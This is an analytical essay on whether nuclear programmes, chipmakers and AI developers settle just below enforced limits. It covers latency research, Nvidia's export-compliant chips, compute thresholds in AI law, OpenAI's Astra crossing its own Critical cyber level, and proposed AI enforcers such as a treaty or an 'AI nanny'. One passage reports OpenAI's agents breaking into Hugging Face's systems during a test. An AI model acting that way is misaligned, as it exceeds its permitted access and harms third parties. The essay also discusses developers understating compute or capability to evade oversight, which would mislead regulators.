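Iran may not be typical. To test whether states in general stop just below a limit, researchers would have to place each nuclear programme on a scale of capability and find the level at which it would have been attacked. Both are hard to establish even for Iran, and nobody has done this for the other states. Political scientists have instead recorded which states could make fissile material, how often other states got into military disputes with them, and when governments bombed nuclear sites or seriously considered it.

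### Thirty-one states with the means

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) listed every enrichment or reprocessing plant they could find from 1939 to 2012. They began with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, because a country without one was unlikely to manage enrichment or reprocessing. Requiring two independent sources for each plant, they found 241 plants in 31 countries. Ten of these countries went on to build nuclear weapons, and 21 did not.

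Most of the 21 were probably far below the line. Fuhrmann and Tkach count a country as latent if it has even one working plant of any size, so Yugoslavia, which could separate small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory, counts the same as Japan. Laboratories made up 40 percent of the plants on their list, and six countries had only one plant.

Economists look for clustering by comparing the number of actors just below a limit with the number expected there if the limit didn't exist. This works for taxpayers because there are millions of them and they all face the same threshold. It can't work for 21 states that faced different enforcers, with no agreed scale of how far each state's nuclear program had advanced.

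The same list contains better evidence about secrecy. Of the 31 countries, 21 built at least one plant covertly. Even if those 21 include all ten countries that acquired weapons, at least eleven of the countries that never acquired them, or more than half, also hid a plant at some point. A state that relies on staying openly below a limit would not do this. Fuhrmann and Tkach think all the secret builders arguably had weapons programmes, though scholars disagree about how much some of them wanted a bomb.

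### Whether latency deters

Fuhrmann and Tkach also asked whether latent states got into fewer conflicts. For pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000, they recorded whether one had started a militarised dispute with the other, meaning a threat, a show of force or fighting. With other factors held at their average, a potential target that had a plant was nearly 40 percent less likely to face a dispute. The result held after they controlled for active weapons programmes, and states with such programmes were not clearly more or less likely to be targeted. Fuhrmann and Tkach call their findings "far from definitive" and do not claim that the plants caused the difference.

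Two years later, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark concluded nearly the opposite, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found no significant link between latency and being the target of a violent dispute, but latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. Other political scientists have since repeated the analysis with Fuhrmann and Tkach's list of plants, this time by country and year up to 2004, and they too found that latency had no significant effect on a state's chance of becoming a target.

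The studies conflict partly because Fuhrmann and Tkach counted all disputes, including threats that came to nothing, whereas Mehta and Whitlark counted only violent ones. A plant might discourage a neighbour from making minor threats but do nothing to stop a determined attacker. The finding on sanctions does not contradict Fuhrmann and Tkach, because they did not study sanctions. The later result is harder to reconcile with theirs, since it covers all disputes and uses the same definition of latency. It suggests that the 40 percent figure depends on how researchers set up the comparison.

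None of these studies provides much evidence about preventive strikes, because most military disputes have nothing to do with nuclear plants, and peacetime raids on such plants are too rare to affect the totals much. A state could have fewer disputes than its neighbours and still lose its reactor to a single raid.

Selection is also a problem, because states choose whether to build these plants. Suppose 20 states could afford one. Ten have friendly neighbours and get into a dispute in one year out of ten. The other ten have an enemy that would bomb the plant, and they get into a dispute in three years out of ten. If only the safe states build, latent states will have a third as many disputes as the others, even though the plants prevented none. The bias can also run the other way, since states with dangerous enemies have the strongest reason to want the option of a bomb. Researchers can allow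 for wealth or military strength, but they can't observe how much a government feared an attack.

Selection matters even more for clustering. In the earlier model, a state that did not know what would trigger a strike and had much to lose from one stayed at the bottom of the range. A real government in that position might never build a plant. It would be adjusting to the threat as much as Iran did, but would not appear on any list of latent states.

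### When governments strike

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) looks at the attackers instead. It collects all the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Serious consideration could mean that a leader authorised a strike, asked another country for help with one, or argued for one in private. A state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had a history of violent conflict with the programme's owner, if the owner's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states had opposed foreign policy interests.

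These factors describe who owns the programme and how the two states get on, not how advanced the programme is. If they matter most, the point that triggers an attack differs for each pair of states, and some pairs have no such point. The United States tolerated enrichment plants in the Netherlands and Japan while it demanded that Iran have none. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that every non-nuclear state whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies had considered or built a bomb. Algeria was hostile to Israel and may have wanted nuclear weapons, but Israel did not attack its reactors, partly because the two had never fought a major war.

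In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They thought an attack was less likely than newspapers suggested, because Iran had never fought an open war with Israel or the United States, and a history of violent conflict was "typically necessary". They counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. In 2024 Iran and Israel fired on each other's territory for the first time, and the following year Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plants. This fits their account, though the large growth of Iran's programme since 2012 may also help explain the bombing.

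More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps report that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Yet Fuhrmann's own historical account attributes American restraint towards China and North Korea partly to the likely toll of a war, and India's restraint towards Pakistan partly to fear of condemnation. Some of this discrepancy may come from how cases are defined. The United States seriously considered bombing North Korea in 1994, so that crisis is grouped with the attacks when attacks and serious consideration of them are pooled, even though North Korean artillery facing Seoul may have prevented a strike.

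An analysis summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme at George Washington University, does account for how far a programme has come. It finds that a state's risk of attack rises as it gets closer to a weapon, especially in territorial disputes. The risk drops sharply once the state has a weapon, but stays higher than for states that never tried to build one. On these results, just short of a weapon is the most dangerous place to stop, and few states that knew this would stop there.

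In Fuhrmann's survey of cases up to 2012, attackers hit the nuclear facilities of four states without nuclear weapons (Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria). Governments seriously considered striking six others (China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa) but did not attack. All six went on to build nuclear weapons, and none of the four has. This is poor evidence that strikes work, since Germany and Iraq also lost wars, and the six may have been spared because they were stronger or better protected. But if the threat of a strike usually persuaded states to stop just below the line, we would expect most of the six to have stopped there, and none did.

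More recent attacks may have made the threat more believable. In *Replication Data for*, a paper on how other countries react to preventive attacks on nuclear programmes, Horschig lists those from 1942 to 2023 and finds an overall increase. The strikes of 2025 and 2026 continue this trend.

### Why the hedgers stopped

Vipin Narang describes three types of hedger, which help to sort the states that did stop. A technical hedger builds up the means to make a bomb, usually through civil work, without any pressing reason to want one. An insurance hedger faces a real threat but has an ally, and would build a bomb if the ally abandoned it or the threat grew much worse. A hard hedger, which faces a threat and has no reliable ally, goes further and keeps many pieces of a weapons programme ready, but a lack of agreement at home usually holds it back.

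In Narang's account, fear of a preventive strike shapes a state's choices only after it has decided to build nuclear weapons. A state with little to fear can then build quickly, one with a powerful protector can rely on it for cover, as Pakistan did in the 1980s, and the rest build in secret. If he is right, the threat of attack mostly explains why some states hide their programmes, and other factors explain why states stop short of building weapons.

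The known cases mostly support him. The table gives what seems to be the main reason in each, although several had more than one.

| Main reason for stopping | States | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of attack | Iran, 2003 and 2012–2013 | Closed its weapons programme; later kept its 20 percent stock below Israel's stated line |
| Fear of attack, with a reward for stopping | North Korea, 1994–2002 | Froze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and promised reactors |
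| A protector's pressure | South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s | Gave up reprocessing when the United States threatened to withdraw support |
| No domestic majority for a bomb | Sweden, 1950s and 1960s | Kept postponing the decision while its parties disagreed, then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| No pressing need | Argentina and Brazil, from the 1980s | Ended their rivalry, kept their enrichment plants and agreed to inspect each other |
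| Civil by-product | Germany, the Netherlands and, on the usual reading, Japan | Built plants to make or recycle reactor fuel |

Only two of the ten states, those in the first two rows, fit the pattern of adjusting to a feared strike. North Korea fits only in part, because it was also paid to stop, and it later built a bomb. Libya might be a third. It gave up a secret programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, but it also wanted an end to sanctions, and it handed over its equipment instead of stopping near a limit. That leaves Iran and one or two doubtful cases, too few to call a cluster.

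Observers would fill in the table differently. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, groups Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as latent states with no intention of building weapons. Fuhrmann, in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, includes Argentina and Germany among the states that have used their bomb-making potential to deter threats or gain influence. Both may be right, since later governments can drop an earlier one's purpose, but then any count of motives depends on the year one chooses.

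Few of the states in the row for civil by-products went further, although they had already done much of the work. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* treats latency as normal for technically advanced countries, almost any of which could build a weapon if it really wanted to. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a civil programme restrains its owner. Others are more likely to detect a parallel weapons programme, and sanctions would do more damage because the state's power stations need foreign fuel and parts. On this account, an enforcer does affect the state's choice, but by threatening its electricity supply rather than by threatening to bomb it.

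### Japan

People name Japan more often than any other state as sitting just below the line on purpose. At the end of 2024 it owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most was in Britain and France, but about 8.6 tonnes was in Japan, enough for more than a thousand bombs by the IAEA's measure. Japan also enriches uranium and has a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho.

The usual explanation for Japan's plutonium stockpile is that the country has almost no fuel of its own and wanted to recycle the fuel it bought. Since 1967 its government has refused to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country, and the public has mostly supported this policy. Japan also accepts the IAEA's wider inspections. If this explanation is right, the plutonium accumulated because the reactors meant to burn it were delayed or closed, and Japan is at most a technical hedger.

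Other evidence points to deliberate hedging. A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper recommended that Japan go without nuclear weapons for the time being, but keep the economic and technical potential to make them and prevent others from interfering with it. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, defended nuclear power partly because it would let Japan make weapons fairly quickly. Recycling spent fuel has also been a poor investment, and by 2024 the owner of the Rokkasho plant had postponed its completion more than 25 times. That doesn't prove a military motive, since there are also local political reasons to continue. The host prefecture agreed to store spent fuel on the understanding that the plant would go ahead, and could demand the fuel's removal if it did not.

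Japan does not stay below the line to avoid a strike, since no government has threatened to bomb its plants. The United States was the enforcer that mattered. It objected in 1977 to Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, but then let it run, and an agreement that took effect in 1988 gave Japan advance consent to reprocess. Japan best fits Narang's category of insurance hedger, a state with dangerous neighbours that relies on an ally but keeps the means to build its own weapons if it loses that ally's protection. In December 2025 an official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan ought to have nuclear weapons, and the government restated its policy against them in response. Japan can risk such talk as long as the United States trusts it.

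### After the strikes on Iran

Since the attacks on Iran, some other governments have moved towards enrichment. Most of them already wanted it before June 2025, however, and so far they have mainly made statements and agreements rather than building plants.

| | Statements and agreements | Enrichment or reprocessing plants |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Said in January 2025 that it would enrich uranium; completed talks on a nuclear agreement with Washington in November 2025 | None known |
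| South Korea | Won American support in November 2025 for a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing | None |
| Türkiye | Foreign minister said in February 2026 that it might have to join a regional nuclear race | None known |
| United Arab Emirates | Renounced both in its 2009 agreement with Washington, but may ask to renegotiate if a neighbour gets better terms | None known |

Saudi Arabia has been the most open about its reasons. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would follow as soon as possible if Iran developed a bomb. Saudi Arabia wants to enrich its own uranium ore at home, officially to fuel power stations it has yet to build. In September 2025, three months after the first strikes on Iran, it signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan. The pact may have been as much a response to Israel's bombing of Qatar a week earlier as to the war on Iran.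 The two governments have deliberately left unclear whether it covers Pakistan's nuclear weapons. If it does, Saudi Arabia has less need for its own enrichment plant.

South Korea's request has little to do with Iran. The country buys its reactor fuel abroad, is running out of room for spent fuel, and faces a North Korea that already has weapons. The American statement of November 2025 supported a process under an existing agreement that requires American consent, but did not authorise a plant. *Nuclear Newcomers Club*, from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, notes that South Korea has no uranium mines either, and that President Lee Jae-myung told Trump it had no plans for nuclear weapons. By Volpe's account, the capability Seoul wants would put it where a state has the most bargaining power, so the request is consistent with civil needs, insurance against losing American protection,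 and a wish for leverage over the United States.

Türkiye has been the most outspoken about nuclear weapons but has the least capability to make them. In 2019, almost six years before the strikes, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan complained that other countries had nuclear missiles while his was told it could not have them. Russia is building Türkiye's first nuclear power station, at Akkuyu, and supplies its fuel, so the project doesn't give Türkiye a way to make fissile material.

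Two opposing predictions follow from the fate of Iran. The first is that states will hedge more. Saudi Arabia and South Korea are asking the United States for permission to do what Iran was bombed for doing, and if they get it, they would have latency without the danger of an American strike. That would appeal to a state that doubts American protection but still depends on it. The agreement would set the limit, so nobody would need to guess what would trigger a strike. The more such agreements Washington signs, the more states will ask for the same terms, beginning with the Emirates.

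The other prediction is that states that can't get permission will hide their nuclear work more often. Iran received more inspections than any comparable state and was bombed anyway, and Iraq turned to a secret programme after Israel destroyed Osirak. Narang's scheme also predicts hiding by a state that wants a bomb, fears prevention and has no protector. But Iran's enemies discovered much of its hidden work, which should discourage imitators, and a state with a large civil nuclear industry has more to lose if it is caught. The states most likely to hide would be those with a dangerous enemy, few nuclear power stations and little foreign trade to lose. South Korea is almost the opposite, and Saudi Arabia, which depends on oil exports, could also lose a great deal.

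The early evidence favours hedging, but it would do so whether or not states were hedging, because governments announce agreements and conceal secret plants. Fuhrmann and Tkach thought that journalists had a fairly good record of finding hidden plants, though often only after years. They warned that their own list of plants might miss recent ones, and gave Iran as an example. For Saudi Arabia, one useful sign will be whether it accepts the IAEA's additional agreement on inspections, since a government that wanted only the nuclear capability the rules permit would lose little by accepting it.

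## Chips and AI models built under regulatory limits, 2022–2026

Too few states have faced a nuclear line for anyone to test whether they cluster just below it, and the line was usually vague. AI firms, however, have worked under published numerical limits since 2022. Governments limit the performance of the chips that American firms may sell to China, and attach legal duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Some AI laboratories have also set limits on their own models' capabilities. A firm that crosses one of these limits does not face a military strike, but it may lose a market, have to answer to regulators or delay a product.

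### The 2022 limit and the chips cut to fit it

AI developers train and run their models on chips that do many simple calculations at once, most of them from the American company Nvidia. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most powerful of these chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2022) required a licence for any chip that met both of two performance thresholds, and planned to refuse most applications.

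The first figure was a performance score equal to the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The second figure was the speed at which the chip exchanges data with chips other than its working memory, and its limit was 600 gigabytes a second. Officials would use the highest value that the maker claimed in a manual or brochure. A chipmaker therefore knew exactly what the limit was and where its own chip stood, which no hedging state has known.

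Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training, could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992. Its links to other Nvidia chips ran at 600 gigabytes a second. Officials presumably set the limits with this chip in mind.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both the performance and link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia kept the performance and slowed the links. The A800, which it announced about a month later, had the same performance score as the A100, and the H800 of 2023 had the same score as the newer and much faster H100. Both exchanged data with other Nvidia chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*, Intel did something similar with its Gaudi 2 chip.

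Nvidia could have brought both chips closer to the limit of 600 gigabytes a second. The rule also counted the connection to the host computer, so the A800 totaled about 464 and the H800 about 528. Nvidia builds its links in steps of 50, so it could have added two steps to the A800 and one to the H800. It may have wanted a safety margin, or this design may have been easier.

Slow links between chips matter most when thousands of chips train one model together. The H800's links were still fast enough for the Chinese company DeepSeek, which said it trained its V3 model on about two thousand H800s.

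### The 2023 measure and the H20

In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed to decide which chips needed a licence. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that parameter, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A performance score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence. The new rule applied to Nvidia's A800 and H800 and, according to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, to several Intel and AMD chips.

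A limit on performance alone would have left another gap, because a buyer could join many weaker chips with fast links. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, which it described as a way to "preempt future workarounds". BIS also created a lower band of chips that a seller could export only after notifying the government. The table uses the figures Export Compliance Daily reported for data-centre chips.

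| Performance score | Density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification |

A chipmaker that wanted to avoid even the notification had few options. A chip with a score of 2,400 would need a density below 1.6, and so an area of more than 1,500 square millimetres, but manufacturers can't print a single chip much larger than 850. The most powerful single chip outside the rules would therefore score just under 2,400, and it would need an area of nearly 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2.

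Nvidia's H20, which it began selling in China in 2024, scores 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the limit of 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. Nvidia also made the RTX 4090D, a Chinese-market version of its best gaming card. It scores about 4,700, just under the limit of 4,800, the only one that applied to gaming cards.

The scores and link speeds below come from Nvidia's published specifications.

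| Chip | Performance score | Links between chips (gigabytes a second) | Position under the rule of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Over both limits of 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Under the 2022 limit on links |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Over both limits of 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Under the 2022 limit on links |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Under the 2023 limits on score and density |

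The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's performance, but its chip-to-chip links are just as fast and it has more memory, because the 2023 rule counted neither. Fast links and large memory are especially useful for running a trained model. Iran did something comparable in 2013, when it limited its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent while installing more centrifuges.

This is a simple case of clustering just below a limit. The government published a number, and Nvidia could design a chip that came within a percent or two of it. Chinese customers wanted the most powerful chip they could legally buy, so Nvidia lost sales with every point its chip fell below the limit, and would have lost nearly all its Chinese sales by crossing it. Nvidia had no reason to design a much less powerful chip unless it expected the government to act against chips below the limit too.

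### Chips below the limit were not safe for long

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

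The A800 had lasted about a year and the H20 slightly longer. Designing chips to the limit still paid, because Nvidia sold about $17 billion of products in China in the year to January 2025, several times what it wrote off that April. A state loses what it has built if an enemy bombs its programme, but Nvidia kept the money from every chip it had already sold. Keeping those earnings makes it worth staying just below a limit even if the enforcer will probably lower it.

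Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that in December 2025, after meeting China's president Xi Jinping, Trump allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same performance score as the H100, more than three times the old limit. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications case by case for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The new policy covered chips scoring below 21,000, and the MI325X scores about 20,900. Officials set this limit to fit chips that already existed, so a chip's score just below a limit doesn't by itself show that its maker aimed for it.

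The policy also replaced a single numerical limit with a list of conditions. Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the chips faced a 25 percent tariff on the way. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of its licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Washington's approval did not guarantee sales, because Beijing had restricted imports of the H200 to promote Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

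Chinese companies could also get around the chip limits by renting time on advanced chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand moved to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. In November 2026 BIS responded with a rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies remote access to chips with a combined performance score above 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s.

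An operator could respond by offering Chinese customers 700 chips at each of several sites. The rule addresses this by counting together data centres that share work over a network, though an operator may still keep its sites separate. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is too early to know how operators will respond. According to the National Law Review, BIS maintains that its 2023 rule had already prohibited such rentals. In BIS's view, operators that thought these rentals were legal may therefore have been breaking the rules for years.

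### Training compute and the law

Legal limits on AI models, unlike those on chips, are based on training compute, the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models above 10^26, ten times as many, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, also uses 10^26 and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

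Critics of the Californian law worry, according to Brookings, that companies will stay just below 10^26 or structure their business to stay under the revenue threshold. Lawmakers have tried to prevent some forms of avoidance. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that California counts the compute used in later modifications as well as in the first training run. The October 2025 text of the New York bill also covered smaller models that a developer derives from a large one.

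Crossing the levels burdens a company far less than losing the Chinese market. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised the burden for a company in either place as time spent "dealing with government agencies" (Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*). In Europe the developer must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents, but it can still train and sell the model.

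Even a small regulatory burden should have a visible effect near the European threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could avoid the duties by cutting the run by a tenth, with hardly any difference in the finished model. A developer planning a run of 4 × 10^25 would have to give up three-quarters of it, and would probably accept the duties instead. If developers respond to the threshold at all, we should see few models just above it and extra ones just below.

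There seems to be no published study that tests whether developers keep AI models just below the line of 10^25 operations, but a rough check is possible. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, lists 33 models up to mid-2025 that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and gives a specific figure for 25 of them. Six of the 25 lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. This range should be nearly empty if developers are staying below the line, but it is the most crowded part of the list.

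This isn't strong evidence that the law has no effect. Epoch AI inferred many figures from the models' scores on standard tests, and such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that really took 0.9 × 10^25 operations could appear at 0.5 or 1.8. Epoch AI raised its estimate for one of the six, Inflection-2.5, from 0.84 to 1.0 because it outperformed an earlier model at that level. Another 22 models are probably below the line, but their estimates are too uncertain to rule them out. However, three of the six have fairly precise estimates, so errors can't explain the whole group.

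A bigger problem is that the European duties began to apply in August 2025, after Epoch AI's list ends. Some of these developers may also never have planned to sell in Europe. The list can therefore show only that developers did not stay below the line in anticipation of the duties.

The list offers even less evidence at 10^26, since only two models have estimates above that level: Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, and Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. Elon Musk's company xAI, which developed Grok-3, plainly did not keep it just below 10^26.

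Later evidence suggests that developers are passing the European threshold of 10^25. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months, and that experts and EU governments wanted the European Commission to update it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. If far fewer appear, one possible reason is that developers are keeping models below these levels. But the top of each range is about three times the bottom, so the comparison would reveal only a very large cluster of models just below either level.

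### Other reasons for models to stay small

A model could also fall below a regulatory threshold for reasons unrelated to the law. By outside estimates, training DeepSeek's V3 took a few times 10^24 operations, well below the European threshold. The company's limited access to advanced chips and its efficient use of them explain this better than fear of European regulation does. American limits on chips may thus have helped keep V3 below the threshold. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, DeepSeek's success led European policymakers to consider changing the threshold.

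Developers can also make a model more capable by using more compute each time it runs, for example by letting it reason for longer before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 because its developer uses 10,000 times as much compute on each use. Such a model would be far below both legal levels. Its developer might have chosen this for purely commercial reasons, so a large number of models below 10^25 would not be enough to show avoidance. A sudden drop in the number of models exactly at 10^25 would be evidence of avoidance, since no commercial reason would produce a drop there.

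According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither the European law nor the revoked American order limits the compute used to run a model. A developer that wanted to avoid the duties could therefore train a smaller model and use more compute to run it. Nvidia similarly gave the H20 chip more memory when the export rule limited only processing power.

Outsiders would struggle to notice if a developer misreported its training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify the reported figure. Chip performance is easier to check, because BIS can read the maker's brochure and customers would complain if a chip were slower than advertised. Nobody buys a model for its training compute, so no customer would complain about a false figure.

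### OpenAI crosses its own line

Some AI companies publish levels of dangerous capability and commit to stronger precautions when a model reaches one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI itself writes the rules, tests the model and decides on the penalty.

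In February 2026 OpenAI for the first time treated a model as having reached "High" cyber capability, the level below "Critical". On 7 August it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, would reach Critical. On 1 September it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known flaws, and in expert assessments it had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model that month, at first restricting its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

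Crossing the line had real but limited drawbacks for OpenAI and its users. OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on Astra, and a significant number of research tasks were still on hold in mid-August. From 7 August it also monitored every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the compute being monitored and describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The safeguards may also block users' legitimate work by mistake.

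A separate incident caused some of this delay. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it then paused some of its training for two weeks, before it knew that Astra might be Critical. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In its statements, OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of the incident from those of the Critical classification, so the full list overstates the effects of the classification.

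| Limit | Can the firm control its position? | Cost of crossing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip limits, 2022–2025 | Yes, within a percent or two | Almost all sales of the chip in China | Nvidia designed chips to fit below them |
| Training compute in law | Yes, before training starts | Risk assessments and reports | Many models passed 10^25, with no visible gap above it |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Only roughly, because tests come after training | Weeks of delay, extra security and monitoring, restricted release | OpenAI crossed it and released the model |

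The penalty for crossing a line explains much of the difference between these cases. Nvidia could sell a weakened chip or no chip, whereas OpenAI could cross its line, add safeguards and still have a product. Even a company that could control its model's capability precisely would have had little reason to stop below the Critical level, because a more capable model is worth more and the penalty took away a fairly small share of that gain. A treaty that capped training compute, as some researchers propose, would raise the penalty much more than any current law on models does.

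OpenAI also could not have aimed precisely for a capability just below its Critical threshold. Its definition relies on judgements such as "many" systems rather than numbers, and nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. The company could still have avoided crossing the threshold by deciding that the evidence fell short. Instead, in August it imposed restrictions because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It may have been cautious after the Hugging Face break-in, and a Critical rating also advertises how capable the model is.

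A company that would lose its product by crossing a capability threshold might test less thoroughly or interpret doubtful results in its own favour. The reported capabilities of its models would then cluster just below the threshold while their real capabilities kept rising. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework now that its models are approaching the framework's capability levels. The company says it wants the framework to cover training as well as release, but because it sets its own limits, it could also raise them.

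## Whether AI projects would stop just below an enforcer's trigger point

OpenAI set its own Critical level, and lost some weeks and some computing power by crossing it. An outside enforcer could take away much more. Writers on advanced AI have proposed several possible enforcers: rival states that sabotage each other's projects, an international agency that polices a treaty, and an AI system with the power to stop others. No such agency or AI system exists, and there seems to be no public case of a state wrecking a rival's AI project to hold it back. The evidence therefore consists of proposals, models and comparisons with uranium and chips.

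### The proposed enforcers

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would disable a rival's AI project before it gave that rival sole control of superintelligence, because a state with such control might dominate all the others. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. But as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out, MAIM relies on preventive sabotage instead of retaliation. That makes it more like Israel's policy towards the Iraqi and Syrian reactors than like the standoff between Washington and Moscow.

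*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the risks of a race. They think it especially plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to dominate the others, a problem rising nuclear states also face.

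A treaty would replace these threats with published limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which European duties begin. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Against violators, the coalition would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and his colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

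An AI system could also be the enforcer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order in which a single decision-maker, such as a world government or an AI, can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with wide surveillance powers, that would hold back dangerous technology until people understood it better. He also wanted it to help end disease and scarcity. A guardian with a narrower mandate would only police projects, leaving each one alone until it came too close to some level of capability.

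### Why projects might gather at the limit

An AI developer has little reason to stop well below an enforcer's trigger point. Volpe's sweet spot for nuclear bargaining lies well short of a weapon, but it has no obvious counterpart in AI. A company that sells access to an AI model gains from every improvement, and a government that wants AI for its army or its economy presumably does too. In the model of nuclear programmes, if the payoff keeps rising up to a known trigger, every state stops exactly at the trigger.

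Developers can also easily aim for a particular amount of training compute, because they plan it before a run starts. The current European threshold does not seem to hold them back, but crossing it only adds duties, whereas a ban would affect everyone who wanted to go further. All 33 models on Epoch AI's list probably used at least ten times the compute that the draft agreement would allow. If their developers had faced the ban and obeyed it, most would have had reason to train just below the limit, at 9.9 × 10^23 operations. That would have produced a much denser cluster than the chip rules did, because those rules affected only a few manufacturers.

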